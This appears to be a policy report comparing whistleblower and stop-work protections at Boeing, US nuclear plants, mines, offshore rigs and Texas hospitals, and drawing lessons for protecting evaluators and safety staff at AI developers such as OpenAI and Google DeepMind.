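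In 2021 Boeing had moved management of the unit away from its design engineers and business divisions, and the panel thought this had reduced the opportunities for retaliation. But it found that some remained, especially in decisions about salary and whom to furlough first. Some members of the unit said that after they raised concerns, their managers treated them differently or gave them new assignments they had not requested. Others officially had new supervisors but still reported to the old ones. The supervisor who set an engineer's pay also took part in the yearly audit of the work she did for the FAA.

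At Boeing, some managers who decided on pay and discipline could also investigate safety reports from their own staff. Employees doubted that the company's reporting portal, Speak Up, was anonymous, and most preferred to tell their manager. In Washington state, Boeing had an agreement on protected reporting with the machinists' union and the FAA, and the panel recommended extending such agreements to every site.

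The effort to prevent interference also made some employees outside the unit wary of discussing compliance with its members, because a heated technical argument could look like interference. Those discussions are valuable because an experienced member can help a colleague fix a design long before anyone has to certify it.

The FAA's panel also heard of cases in which agency managers made agreements with Boeing that overruled both the unit member and the FAA's own oversight team, without consulting either. A member who stood firm against her employer could therefore still be overruled by the regulator. The FAA announced in *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024) that it had accepted all 53 of the panel's recommendations.

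A dispute from the same year illustrates the panel's concern about careers. The engineers' union SPEEA (2024) said that two members had received damaging performance reviews after resisting heavy pressure from Boeing while doing delegated work. Boeing had sent the FAA a report on the matter but refused to give it to the union, which wanted it for one engineer's appeal. The company said its own investigation had found no retaliation.

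### The fine of 2025 and the return of delegated work

In September 2025 the FAA (2025) proposed fining Boeing $3,139,319 for violations between September 2023 and February 2024. In one of them, a Boeing employee outside the unit pressed a member to sign off a 737 MAX that the member had already found noncompliant, so that the company could meet its delivery schedule. Congress had banned such interference about three years earlier. The proposed fines also covered hundreds of quality violations, and the FAA did not say how much was for the pressure on the unit member.

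Boeing paid the full $3.1 million in January 2026, but the payment became public only in September, when Reuters published *Boeing paid $3.1 million fine to FAA over widespread safety violations* (Shepardson, 2026). Senator Richard Blumenthal had called such fines a cost of doing business, and he appears to be right, since the fine equals roughly 25 minutes of Boeing's 2024 revenue of about $66.5 billion. The FAA said it had used its maximum authority. A personal fine might worry a supervisor much more, but the FAA does not appear to have announced one under the 2020 law.

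As a stronger sanction, the FAA can take back work it has delegated. It stopped Boeing from issuing airworthiness certificates for the 737 MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. From September 2025 the agency and the company issued them in alternate weeks, and the FAA (2026) reports that their findings were comparable. The FAA returned the work in full on 20 July 2026.

Those alternate weeks were a useful test, because Boeing's staff might have found fewer defects in Boeing's weeks if they were under pressure. But everyone involved knew that the FAA was comparing results and that Boeing would get its powers back if they matched. The test also covered only the last stage of production, so it provides little evidence about engineers who approve designs.

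### Did the law reduce the pressure?

The surveys do not settle whether the law worked. *Boeing employees' safety independence is under scrutiny by FAA* (Levin) reports that 35% of the Boeing employees the FAA surveyed from May to July 2021 raised conflicts of interest or a lack of independence. In its covering letter, quoted by Stars and Stripes (2021), the agency said the unit's structure gave "ample opportunity for interference rather than independence". The 35% is not directly comparable with the 39% from 2016, because Boeing ran the earlier survey, with different wording and probably different respondents. The 2021 survey also took place only months after the law passed, so it is more useful as a late baseline than as a test of the law.

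Boeing's own surveys would be a better guide. Aviation Week's *Survey Highlights Issues Within Boeing's Delegated Workforce* reports that the company surveyed about 1,000 unit members in 2019 and about the same number in 2022, when 71% replied. Boeing's annual safety report (2025) describes "continued improvement" in the share of members who said in 2024 that they could work free from interference, but it gives no percentage. The panel had asked Boeing for measures of whether its reforms to the unit were working, and Boeing supplied none.

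In Boeing's May 2024 survey of its wider workforce, only 47% of respondents agreed that schedule pressure did not lead their team to lower its standards, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2024).

Conditions for unit members have probably improved somewhat, mainly because Boeing separated the unit from the people who design and sell aircraft. The law and the FAA's scrutiny helped bring about that separation. There is much less evidence that the ban on interference deterred anyone by itself, and neither reform stopped the company from deciding members' pay and promotion.

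### Where the comparison with AI fails

A Boeing engineer who refuses to sign can cite the published airworthiness standard that a part fails, and the FAA has technical staff who can check whether she is right. An AI evaluator usually has no such standard to cite. No American agency has to certify a model before its release, so the evaluator has no delegated authority that the government could withdraw.

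Pilots use NASA's confidential reporting system partly because reporting can spare them an FAA suspension. An AI evaluator has no licence to lose and fears her employer instead, so a reporting system for AI would need the EU's limits on employers rather than the American immunity. Her identity would also be hard to disguise, because perhaps a dozen people know that a particular model failed a particular test, while thousands of pilots fly the same type of aircraft. Confidential reporting is more promising in hospitals, where many nurses in different places use the same software and their reports would be difficult to trace.

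Congress could forbid managers at AI developers to press an evaluator to change or withhold a result. This ban would not require a licence or an airworthiness standard, and investigators could compare the original test records with what the company later reported. To avoid the weakness in the Boeing law, the ban would have to cover later decisions about the evaluator's ratings, pay and assignments as well as threats made before she signs.

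## How nuclear power protects workers who raise safety concerns

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American nuclear plants, treats retaliation against almost any worker who raises a safety concern as a breach of its regulations. This rule is much broader than the ban on interfering with Boeing's certification engineers, which covers only the people who do delegated work for the FAA. The NRC can fine the plant even if the worker never sues. Inspectors see only a small part of what happens at a plant, so they depend on workers there to report the rest, and one dismissal may keep a whole department from raising concerns.

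### A worker's claim and a regulator's penalty

Section 211 of the Energy Reorganization Act protects workers who report a suspected safety violation to their employer or the NRC, or who refuse to do something illegal after telling the employer why. A worker has 180 days after the retaliation to complain to the Department of Labor. She needs to show only that her report or refusal was a contributing factor in the retaliation, and she can go to federal court if the department has not decided within a year. The 1984 rulings on quality-control inspectors concerned an earlier version of this section.

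The NRC's own rule, 10 CFR 50.7, also bars companies that hold or seek a reactor licence, and their contractors, from discriminating against workers who raise safety concerns. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Employee protection* (2011) defines discrimination to include dismissal and other actions that affect pay or conditions of employment. Under the NRC's matching rule for companies that transport radioactive material, the Department of Labor can order reinstatement, back pay and damages for the worker, while the NRC can fine the company or revoke its licence.

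The NRC considers managers' rank when judging how serious retaliation is. In a case from the 1990s, it assigned retaliation by senior corporate managers its highest severity level, with a base fine of $100,000. Under a separate rule on deliberate misconduct, it can also ban individual managers from nuclear work, a kind of penalty that Boeing's supervisors do not face.

A case at the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federally owned power company, went through the two procedures in parallel. Violation Tracker, a database of corporate penalties, records that in October 2001 the NRC proposed an $88,000 fine for discrimination against a power maintenance specialist. He appears to have been Curtis Overall, who in 1995 reported broken screws from a system that uses ice to cool the reactor building after an accident. TVA laid him off the following year. A Department of Labor judge ruled in his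 favor in 1998, and the department's appeals body upheld the ruling in April 2001.

The Labor Department's ruling got Overall his job back, but it did not go on TVA's record with the NRC. Holding the company accountable to its regulator required a separate NRC procedure. That procedure led to a fine, but Overall received none of the money. Together, the two procedures took about six years.

### How the NRC looks for fear among workers

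Most frightened workers never complain to anyone, so the NRC also tries to find out whether people at a plant are keeping concerns to themselves. It wants plants to have a "safety conscious work environment", in which workers feel free to raise concerns with their managers and with the NRC. It set out this policy in May 1996 but has never made it a binding regulation, so it cannot fine a plant merely because its staff are afraid to speak up.

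The NRC expects plants to train managers to respond to concerns and to give workers more than one way to raise them. Plants usually have an employee concerns programme outside the chain of command, and many have a board of senior staff that checks proposed dismissals for signs of retaliation.

NRC inspectors interview workers during periodic inspections of how a plant finds and fixes its faults. They ask whether people would hesitate to report a problem, whether they trust the concerns programme, and whether they know of anyone who suffered for speaking up. These interviews are a decent way to find a department where many people are afraid, but they are less likely to find one frightened engineer, who may not confide in an inspector if her manager knows she was interviewed.

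If inspectors find a department where workers keep quiet about safety concerns, the NRC may send the company a chilling effect letter. The letter carries no fine. The NRC asks the company to explain in writing, typically within about a month, what caused the problem and how it will fix it, and then inspects again. TVA received one in March 2016 about the control room staff at its Watts Bar plant in Tennessee. The NRC (2026) sent another this year to the nuclear company Holtec, after an inspection found a chilled work environment.

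The NRC can issue these letters without proving why a manager dismissed a particular person, which is the hardest part of a retaliation claim. It has to establish only that workers are afraid to report, and it can act before anyone loses a job. No American agency has the authority to interview an AI developer's safety staff as the NRC interviews nuclear workers.

### The fine that TVA never paid

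In August 2020 the NRC (2020) announced a $606,942 fine against TVA, a five-year ban from licensed work for one of its executives, and a notice of violation for another manager. It said two former employees had suffered after complaining of a chilled work environment. By November 2021 the NRC had withdrawn all three actions.

The dispute began on 9 March 2018, when Erin Henderson, TVA's director of corporate nuclear licensing, accused several colleagues of trying to intimidate and undermine her. According to the Atomic Safety and Licensing Board's *Memorandum and Order* (2021), they included Beth Wetzel, who worked under her, and Michael McBrearty, from the Sequoyah plant. A TVA lawyer investigated and upheld the complaint against McBrearty. TVA put him on paid leave, and he resigned in August to take another job.

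Wetzel had meanwhile written to Joseph Shea, the vice president Henderson reported to, that Henderson used company procedures "as punitive and retaliatory tools". The lawyer decided that Wetzel had become disrespectful by repeating such allegations, and TVA's legal office recommended dismissing her. An executive review board, which included a representative of the employee concerns programme, found no sign of retaliation. TVA dismissed her in January 2019.

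Each side accused the other of retaliation. NRC staff believed Wetzel and McBrearty, and argued that the lawyers' investigation and the review board were "cover" for punishing them. TVA told Utility Dive that it had investigated the same events and reached a different conclusion.

The case against the individuals failed first. The NRC had banned Shea immediately, before he had a hearing. A panel of NRC administrative judges found that the agency's staff had produced no evidence that the review board and the lawyers had acted as cover, and the commissioners unanimously agreed in January 2021. A week later the staff withdrew the ban on Shea and the notice against Henderson. They also lowered the severity of the charges against TVA, as the NRC's *Reduction of Severity Levels in the October 29, 2020, Order* records.

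On 3 November 2021 another panel dismissed three of the four charges against TVA and part of the fourth. It held that section 211 and the NRC's rule forbid only retaliation that changes a worker's pay, terms, conditions or privileges of employment. Henderson's complaint, TVA's investigation and a reasonable period of paid leave did not meet that standard. NRC staff had wanted to use the broader civil rights test of whether the treatment might dissuade a reasonable worker from complaining.

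The judges left the question of Wetzel's dismissal for a hearing because the two sides disagreed about the facts. The hearing never took place. The staff withdrew the remaining charge and the fine on 8 November, and the Atomic Safety and Licensing Board's *Order* (2021) closed the case two days later. The NRC's judges therefore never decided whether TVA had retaliated against her.

In Pillsbury's *NRC Rescinds Entire Enforcement Action Against TVA* (2021), TVA's lawyers welcomed the result. They argued that under the NRC staff's approach, an employee could hardly report harassment, or an employer investigate it, without risking a violation. That is a fair objection to two of the charges, but the ruling on paid leave is more worrying for people who oversee AI systems. An AI developer could put an evaluator on fully paid leave for the three weeks before a launch while it investigates a complaint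 about her tone, which would prevent her from objecting to the launch without reducing her pay.

The case also shows that a review board can protect an employer as well as a worker. The NRC encourages companies to check dismissals for retaliation. When TVA's board approved this dismissal, the approval became evidence that Shea had acted in good faith. Treating it as evidence is reasonable if the board examines the facts itself, but much less so if the board relies on an investigation by the company's own lawyers.

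### What happens when the NRC overrules its own staff

The NRC's engineers and inspectors are overseers too, and the agency sometimes overrules them. Under its Differing Professional Opinion (DPO) programme, an employee or contractor can formally challenge an established position and get a reasoned answer. A separate procedure, non-concurrence, covers drafts. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Chillin' at the NRC* gives the example of an inspector who disagrees with a report on an inspection she did not take part in. She had no draft to object to, but she can file a DPO.

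The current rules are in a directive from the NRC (2023). An employee who disagrees with an agency position should normally try to settle the matter informally first. She then fills in a form that describes the agency's position, explains why she disagrees, and sets out what could happen if the agency does not change its position. She may also suggest people for the panel that will review her case. She can do all this during working hours. If she wants confidentiality, a manager can submit the form for her.

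The programme manager and the director of enforcement check that the case qualifies, and may try to broker a quick agreement. If that fails, they set up a panel, normally of three people. If the employee has provided a list of candidates, one member should come from it. The chair cannot be her supervisor or her supervisor's boss, and as far as possible nobody on the panel should have helped form the position she is challenging. The panel agrees a summary of the issues with her and then investigates. It should ignore her qualifications and her possible motives.

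The panel's recommendations are not binding. The head of the office that took the original position, or a deputy, normally makes the decision and must explain it in writing. Employees, but not contractors, can appeal the decision to the agency's top official for operations or, for some offices, to the commissioners.

| Step | Who is responsible | Goal, in business days |
|---|---|---|
| Screening | Programme manager and director of enforcement | 10 |
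| Attempt at a quick agreement | Programme manager | 10 |
| Setting up the panel | Programme manager, with the employee and the decision-maker | 10 |
| Review and report | Panel | 75 |
| Decision | Head of the office concerned, or a deputy | 30 |
| Filing an appeal | Employee | 15 |
| Decision on the appeal | Top operations official or commissioners | 77 |

If every step takes as long as the goals allow, the process lasts 227 business days, or more than ten months. Meanwhile, the employee must carry out the work that follows from a final decision, even if she thinks the decision is wrong.

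When the case closes, the NRC posts the file on an internal website and keeps it for 30 years. If the employee asks for the file to be public, managers decide how much to release, and she can have her name removed. These records are useful to outsiders, who could not request copies of objections that staff had made only in conversation. Representative Marcy Kaptur and Senator Patty Murray, in a letter published in September by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026), asked the NRC for every differing professional opinion and non-concurrence on its current overhaul of nuclear regulation, with management's responses.

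### Does the DPO programme work?

Few people use the DPO process. An NRC poster charts DPOs on an axis that stops at ten a year, and non-concurrences on one that goes up to 25. The NRC doesn't appear to publish how often a DPO changes the agency's position, although a researcher could work out a partial figure by going through the public files.

A low number of DPOs could mean that staff settle most disagreements informally or that they are afraid to file. *Differing Views Program Improvement Project* (Harrison, 2018), an internal review, makes this point and does not treat the number as a measure of success. The managers and staff Harrison interviewed largely agreed that the NRC should keep the programme even if it never changed a decision, because it gives people a formal answer. A formal answer may be good for morale, but providing one is a low standard for a safety procedure. The review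 also used the agency's data to confirm that cases were taking too long.

A slow review of a differing professional opinion (DPO) matters most when the disputed decision covers a short period. *NRC's Decision Making* (Lochbaum, 2017) describes DPOs about the Palo Verde plant in Arizona, where one of a reactor's two emergency generators had exploded. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) let the reactor run without that generator for up to 21 days, and then for up to 62. Under the NRC's current goals for reviewing DPOs, the 62 days would run out before the review panel had to report.

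There is little evidence on whether filing a DPO harms a person's career. In 2014 the NRC surveyed the 12 people who had filed DPOs and still worked there. All nine who replied said that management had heard their views, and eight said that the panel was sufficiently independent and that they were treated fairly. But the survey would have missed anyone who left because their career had suffered. Fear of retaliation has been a persistent concern. A review panel for the NRC (2002) recommended steps to reduce it and a new right of appeal. The NRC completed a further study of reprisals in 2018.

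The current directive forbids managers from holding a DPO against someone in an appraisal, but this rule can be hard to enforce. In 2013 Michael Peck, formerly the NRC's senior inspector at the Diablo Canyon plant in California, argued in a DPO that the plant had not shown it could withstand earthquakes on nearby faults. The agency rejected his argument and then his appeal. He later claimed retaliation under section 211. Congress had extended that section to NRC employees in 2005, but a federal appeals court ruled in 2021 that Congress had not clearly allowed them to bring claims against the government. His case therefore ended without a decision on whether the agency had retaliated. NRC staff can still use other routes, including the agency's inspector general.

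An AI evaluator whose managers have released a model against her advice could use a procedure like this without showing that the company had broken any law. She would only need to explain why she disagreed, and someone senior would have to answer her reasons in writing. Whistleblower laws often do not provide this. OpenAI's GPT-4o testers would have found the form hard to fill in, but a panel could at least have run more tests. A developer would need a much faster version, probably with a pause on the release, and should not leave the decision to the executive who approved the launch.

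### Millstone

Section 211 and the NRC's rule already existed when the Millstone plant in Connecticut became the industry's best-known case of retaliation. In 1993 the NRC fined the plant's owner, Northeast Utilities, $100,000 over the harassment of Paul Blanch, an engineer who had reported faulty instruments. A large reactor can produce several times that much worth of electricity in a day, so the fine gave the company little reason to change.

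By then another engineer, George Galatis, had found that the plant routinely moved all of one reactor's fuel into the storage pool during refuelling, which the reactor's safety analysis did not allow. He spent about two years trying to get his managers to deal with it. He then went to the NRC and learned that its staff had known about the practice for years. Time magazine put the story on its cover in March 1996.

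By that spring all three Millstone reactors were out of service, and none could restart without the NRC's approval. In October the NRC ordered the company to hire an independent organisation to monitor how it treated workers who raised concerns. One reactor never restarted, and the first of the other two returned to service in the summer of 1998. The two years with no reactor running cost the company far more than any fine and gave its managers a strong reason to satisfy the monitor.

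Millstone's workers had legal protection, but it depended on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which had tolerated the problem they were reporting. Conditions improved only after publicity forced the NRC to use its power over the plant's licence. An AI regulator might need a similar power to hold back the release of an AI system.

### Davis-Besse

In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking boric acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the lid of the reactor vessel. Only a steel lining less than half an inch thick held back the high-pressure water inside.

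The plant's staff had reported deposits of acid and rust for years, often through the official system for recording faults. Managers accepted the reports but put off the work, and a ban on retaliation does not prevent such delays.

The NRC also had a chance to find the damage sooner. In late 2001, after cracks had turned up in similar reactor lids at other plants, its staff drafted an order to shut Davis-Besse for an inspection by the end of the year. The owner, FirstEnergy, wanted to wait until the next refuelling, and the agency agreed to a compromise date of 16 February. The NRC's inspector general later concluded that the agency had made that decision largely to limit the company's costs, although the agency's chairman disputed this. A DPO would have been too slow to help, because the plant was due to shut down in about ten weeks.

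One engineer, Andrew Siemaszko, said that FirstEnergy dismissed him for pressing it to clean and inspect the lid. The NRC banned him from the industry for five years, and in 2008 a jury convicted him of misleading the agency about the lid's condition. His supporters called him a scapegoat. Whether or not he was one, an overseer who signs a record that makes a problem look solved may later lose legal protection and be blamed for the harm.

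The NRC kept Davis-Besse closed for two years, partly to check that its workers were willing to raise concerns and that managers acted on them. In 2005 it fined FirstEnergy $5.45 million, its largest penalty up to then. The following year it changed its routine oversight of all plants so that inspectors who find a fault also consider whether the plant's safety culture contributed, for example because managers had left earlier reports unresolved. This reform addressed the cause of the damage more directly than a stronger ban on retaliation would have.

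## Rights to stop or refuse work in mines, on oil rigs and in nursing

Managers can delay acting on reports like those at Davis-Besse. American miners, offshore crews and Texas nurses have rights they can use before the disputed work goes ahead, but the rules for each group differ in whether they protect the job, the worker or the worker's professional licence.

### Miners' pay while a case is pending

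Section 105(c) of the Federal Mine Safety and Health Act of 1977 forbids mine operators to dismiss a miner for exercising safety rights. According to the Department of Labor, these include refusing to work in unsafe conditions. The tests for whether a refusal is protected come mainly from the independent commission that hears mine-safety cases. The miner must honestly and reasonably believe that the task is hazardous. She normally has to tell the operator what worries her, so that it can fix the problem or explain why there isn't one. She keeps her protection even if she is mistaken, for example if she refuses to drive a truck because the brakes feel soft and a mechanic later finds nothing wrong with them.

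If a mine operator dismisses a miner, she has 60 days to complain to the Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA), part of the Department of Labor. Unless the complaint is frivolous, the department asks the Federal Mine Safety and Health Review Commission to reinstate her while the case continues, and the commission must do so. If the operator objects, the hearing covers only whether the complaint is frivolous. The aviation procedure that the federal AI bills borrow sets a stricter test for reinstatement, because the department must first find reasonable cause to believe the complaint.

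Because the threshold is so low, some miners will return to work and then lose their cases. The operator pays their wages in the meantime but usually gets work in return. Without temporary reinstatement, a miner with a good case might go unpaid for a year or more and have to drop it.

The Federal Mine Safety and Health Review Commission's *Decision and Order of Temporary Reinstatement of Jamie M. Koslop* illustrates how quickly a miner can be temporarily reinstated. The department applied on 28 January 2025 on behalf of Koslop, a labourer at a Pennsylvania mine, and a judge ordered his reinstatement about four weeks later. The commission's rules allow 10 days for the operator to request a hearing, 10 more to hold it and seven to decide, so a contested application should take roughly four weeks. Koslop's total wait was longer because MSHA had to look into his complaint before the department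 could apply.

The two sides can also agree on "economic" reinstatement, in which the operator pays the miner but she doesn't return to the site. ISHN's *Most discrimination complaints filed on behalf of miners in 2014* (2015) describes such an agreement at Riverside Cement, which later settled the case by fully reinstating the miner with back pay.

If MSHA investigates further and decides that a miner's complaint has no merit, she may still pursue the case herself. According to *What Operators Should Know About Temporary Reinstatement*, by Fisher Phillips, a law firm that represents employers, the commission held that temporary reinstatement should continue in that situation, but two federal appeals courts rejected its view. In the regions those courts cover, a miner no longer receives wages through reinstatement while she pursues the case herself.

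The Department of Labor requested temporary reinstatement for miners about six times a year from 1993 to 2008 and about 25 times a year from 2009 to 2012. ISHN reported that in 2014 the department made 45 requests and filed 49 discrimination complaints. These figures count only cases the department took to the commission, so they leave out miners whose complaints it turned down. The increase probably had more to do with a more active department than with a rise in retaliation, since the department was also urging miners to use their rights. More recent totals are hard to find.

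### Stopping work on an oil rig

The explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig in April 2010 killed 11 workers. Since 2013, US rules have required offshore operators to give all personnel the authority to stop work that creates an imminent danger, or to decline a task, "without fear of reprisal". The eCFR text defines imminent danger as any condition that could reasonably be expected to cause death, serious physical harm or significant environmental harm.

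Anyone who is told to stop must comply immediately. The person in charge of the job must make sure the work stops in an orderly way, since abandoning a well halfway through an operation can be dangerous. Work may resume only when the person with "ultimate work authority" on the facility decides that the danger does not exist or has passed, and someone must record that decision in writing.

The operator must name the person with ultimate work authority and make sure everyone knows who it is, even when several facilities are working together. This requirement addresses a problem on the Deepwater Horizon, where the captain and the installation manager were each in charge of the rig in different circumstances, and the crew were unsure who could order an emergency disconnection from the well.

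The rules do much less for a worker who stops a job. If an operator's safety programme falls short, the regulator can issue a notice, fine the operator or start to disqualify it from operating offshore, but none of these sanctions gives a dismissed worker back pay. In July 2010 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have given offshore workers a retaliation claim, but it never became law. Crew on rigs that count as vessels may have a claim under a separate law for seamen.

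Contracted workers are in a weaker position. Crowell & Moring's *BOEMRE Proposes Additional SEMS Program Requirements* notes that the proposed rule authorised "any and all personnel" to stop work. The final rule also covers contracted workers. But an operator can ask a drilling contractor not to send a worker back, and the contractor has good reason to keep its client happy. North Sea workers call this NRB, for "not required back".

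Oil companies didn't object to stop-work authority the way California's hospitals objected to AB 2575. Ken Hurwitz, a lawyer who represents oil and gas companies, points out that none of the companies commenting on the proposal worried about misuse by disgruntled employees. This may be because the operator can end a stoppage within the hour if its senior person on the facility finds no danger.

Nobody seems to have published a count of how often offshore workers stop a job. Operators should have the data, since they must document every decision to resume. An article in Energy Voice, an industry news site, found very little research on whether these workers feel confident enough to use their right to stop work. It suggested that production pressure and worries about job security would discourage them. Macrae said at a workshop covered by National Academies Press that workers in the Gulf of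 Mexico tended not to question authority.

The available figure for how often workers intervene is weak. A post in the gCaptain forum's thread *Deepwater Horizon* quotes a 2010 survey by a consultancy, The RAD Group, of more than 2,600 employees in 14 countries. Respondents said they intervened in 39% of the unsafe operations they saw, and about a fifth of those interventions failed, so they stopped roughly 31%. Most of those who kept quiet expected the other person to get angry or carry on regardless, and did not blame company pressure. By contrast, experts interviewed by Safety+Health said workers in industry generally feared punishment, or knew that another department would have to speed up to compensate. These explanations overlap, because a colleague is more likely to resent an interruption when the job is already late.

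Researchers linked to Griffith University in Australia have studied stop-work decisions. *We can stop work, but then nothing gets done* (Weber, MacGregor and colleagues, 2018) concluded that stopping depends on the circumstances of the work as well as the worker's willingness. *Deciding to stop work or deciding how work is done?* (Havinga, Bancroft and Rae, 2021) found that people often stopped work, but usually to decide how to do it and rarely because of a procedure. Havinga said on the podcast *The Safety of Work* that he had found only one case in which someone stopped because of a rule.

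Many overrides of AI systems are probably just as undramatic. A nurse who says "let me check his blood pressure first" has paused the response to an alert without invoking any right. Formal authority to stop is important in the rarer case where the other person says no.

### Texas's safe harbour for nurses

Texas nurses can use a procedure called safe harbour when someone asks them to do something that they believe would breach their duty to a patient. It works roughly as follows, according to the statute in Justia's *Request for Peer Review Committee Determination* (2025) and the state regulator's guidance in the Texas Board of Nursing's *General Information About Safe Harbor* (2020):

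1. Before she carries out the instruction, the nurse tells her supervisor in writing that she is invoking safe harbour, and briefly says why. If a patient needs her at once, she can say it aloud, and the supervisor must write it down for both of them to sign. She can also invoke it partway through a shift if the assignment changes.
2. She decides whether to go ahead while she waits for a review. If she does, the board cannot discipline her for it during that time. She may not go ahead with anything criminal or unprofessional, such as falsifying a record, or with care that she lacks the skill to give safely.
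3. Before she leaves at the end of the shift, she writes a full account of the request and the duty that she thinks it would breach.
4. A committee made up mostly of nurses decides whether the instruction would breach her duty. It has 14 days, under the Texas Board of Nursing's rules.
5. The committee sends its finding to the chief nurse, who must record her reasons if she disagrees.

The employer may not punish a nurse for making a request in good faith, meaning with a reasonable factual or legal basis, and she can sue if it does. Her position is less certain if she also refuses the instruction. A separate section of Texas law protects good-faith refusals, but the employer may dispute that she refused in good faith. The employer must consider the committee's finding before disciplining her for refusing, but need not follow it if the chief nurse believes in good faith that the committee misjudged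 the nurse's duty.

In Texas, Adam Hart could have invoked safe harbour aloud when the charge nurse told him to give the fluids.

### Judgement by fellow nurses

Governor Newsom objected to having a labour official judge clinical care. Texas avoids this objection by having nurses decide what the nurse's duty required, so a court has to decide only whether the employer punished her for requesting that decision.

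According to the Texas Board of Nursing's *Frequently Asked Questions*, at least three-quarters of the committee must be nurses. If a registered nurse makes the request, only registered nurses may vote, and if possible one of them should know her area of practice. Nobody with authority over her employment may sit on the committee, and the supervisor who gave the instruction may appear only as a witness.

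The committee's members still usually work for the same employer as the nurse. The employer can make the review more independent by hiring another organisation to run it, but does not have to. The members also have some reason to be wary of siding with the nurse, because a chief nurse who thinks they acted in bad faith must report them to the board. That duty is meant to deter sham reviews, but an annoyed chief nurse could threaten to report an honest committee.

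There is little evidence on how well safe harbour works in Texas. No central count of requests exists, because the board tells nurses not to send it their requests and the committees' proceedings are confidential. The Texas Department of State Health Services' *2025 Early Career Nurses Survey* (2025) found that 18.2% of nurses in their first five years were "not confident" in their ability to ask about their safe-harbour rights, while only 4% were not confident about speaking up over a safety concern. Many new nurses who would raise a problem may therefore not know how to protect themselves when they do.

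New Mexico has a similar law, and a survey a year after it took effect gives a rough idea of how nurses use it. In the New Mexico Legislature's *The Safe Harbor For Nurses Survey, One Year Later*, 21% of 463 respondents said that they or a colleague had been in a situation that justified invoking safe harbour, but only 8% said that they or a colleague had invoked it. Of that 8%, 6% reported retaliation, 31% reported none and 63% did not know. The 6% is only about two people, too few to give a reliable estimate of the real rate. The written comments are more informative. One nurse said that a supervisor had laughed at the request, and another wrote, "Are you kidding, we would lose our jobs."

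### An unsafe discharge

Suppose a hospital's software recommends sending a 79-year-old man home two days after a hip operation. His nurse finds he has become confused, and she fears he will fall or take his blood thinners wrongly. The manager in charge of beds tells her to start the discharge anyway. The table shows what would happen under each legal design.

| Design | The patient that afternoon | The nurse's pay if the hospital dismisses her | If she was honestly wrong |
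|---|---|---|---|
| Mine Act | Goes home if a colleague completes the discharge | Resumes within weeks of an application | Keeps her protection if her belief was reasonable |
| Offshore rules | Stays until a named senior person clears the discharge | Stops, with no remedy under these rules | The discharge resumes, and reprisals break the rules |
| Texas safe harbour | Stays only if she refuses or persuades the manager | Stops unless she sues and wins | Other nurses judge her, and the request itself cannot count against her |

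Only the offshore design reliably takes effect before the patient is harmed, because it requires everyone else to stop too. Under the mining and nursing designs, the manager can ask another nurse to finish the paperwork. The offshore design would work in a hospital only if the power to restart the discharge belonged to a senior doctor with no responsibility for freeing beds. The offshore rule's definition of danger would probably cover new confusion in a patient on blood thinners, but not a vague impression that he isn't ready to leave.

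Of the three sets of rules, mining law would do the most to keep the nurse paid if it applied to her. A hospital that sincerely believed she was dangerous would not want her back on the ward, but economic reinstatement would let it pay her to stay at home until the case was decided.

The Texas procedure handles honest mistakes best of the three, because people who know the work decide what the nurse's duty was. Mining law also protects a reasonable mistake, but under that approach a judge without clinical training would have to assess it. But a doctor normally has to order a discharge. If the nurse objects that the order is medically unreasonable, Texas law has the hospital's medical staff or medical director decide, and their decision is final. The nurses on the committee would have no say over a doctor who had simply accepted the software's recommendation.

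Safe harbour also makes it easy for a nurse to record her objection and then do what she was told. That protects her licence while the committee deliberates, but the patient could have been home for two weeks by the time it reports. The procedure doesn't protect her from a lawsuit, and her written objection shows that she foresaw the danger.

A hospital could combine the three by holding a disputed discharge until a named doctor has examined the patient, paying the nurse throughout any later dispute, and asking a panel of nurses whether her objection was reasonable. The main drawback would be delay. If a large hospital discharged 100 patients a day and nurses delayed five of them by two hours each, it would lose 10 bed-hours a day, less than half of one bed's capacity.

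## Reporting channels and safety decisions inside AI companies

No law lets an evaluator at an AI developer halt a model's release the way an offshore worker can halt a drilling operation. Apart from the whistleblower statutes, she can rely only on her employer's promises, which the employer can usually change without her consent.

### The Right to Warn letter

Until May 2024, OpenAI pressed departing employees to sign contracts that barred them from criticising the company. Those who refused risked losing their vested equity. The ban had no end date and covered even criticism based on public facts (Bullock and Arnold, 2025). OpenAI apologised soon after the press revealed the contracts, and promised not to enforce them.

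In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Eleven were from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, according to CryptoSlate's *OpenAI, DeepMind insiders demand AI whistleblower protections*. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws focus on illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. They asked AI companies to do four things:

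1. Stop making or enforcing agreements that ban criticism over risks, and stop using vested pay to punish such criticism.
2. Give current and former staff an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
3. Let staff criticise risks openly, as long as they protect trade secrets.
4. Not retaliate against anyone who publishes confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

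The first request has had the most success. According to the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a German non-profit, OpenAI removed the clauses from future contracts and released former employees from them, except where the promise not to criticise was mutual. Anthropic dropped similar terms from its standard agreements and said it would not enforce existing ones against employees who raised safety concerns.

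In October 2026 Andreas Kirsch, a senior research scientist who had just resigned from Google DeepMind in Britain, published a clause from an agreement he had signed in 2024, saying that it "forbids any criticism forever". IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* reports that a Google executive then told staff the company would not enforce the clause against people who leave. Google has also removed the lifetime restriction for new hires but has not amended existing contracts. Current staff want those contracts amended, according to NDTV's *Google AI Staff Want Freedom To Warn Public About Risks*.

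British law voids a clause like this insofar as it would stop a worker making a protected disclosure. But a protected disclosure must contain information that tends to show a specific failure, such as a danger to someone's health. A researcher who says only that Google's safety team is too small, or that its managers are complacent, may not be making a protected disclosure. The clause can still restrict a lot of useful criticism. It may also deter people who have a legal right to speak but don't want to pay a lawyer to confirm it.

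### How OpenAI handles a concern

OpenAI published its whistleblowing policy in October 2024, before any other leading AI developer. In January 2026 it replaced the three-page original with a 13-page version. The new policy covers employees, interns, contractors and anyone else who provides services to the company (OpenAI, 2026). A freelance tester who has no claim under California's whistleblower statutes therefore at least has OpenAI's promise not to retaliate against her.

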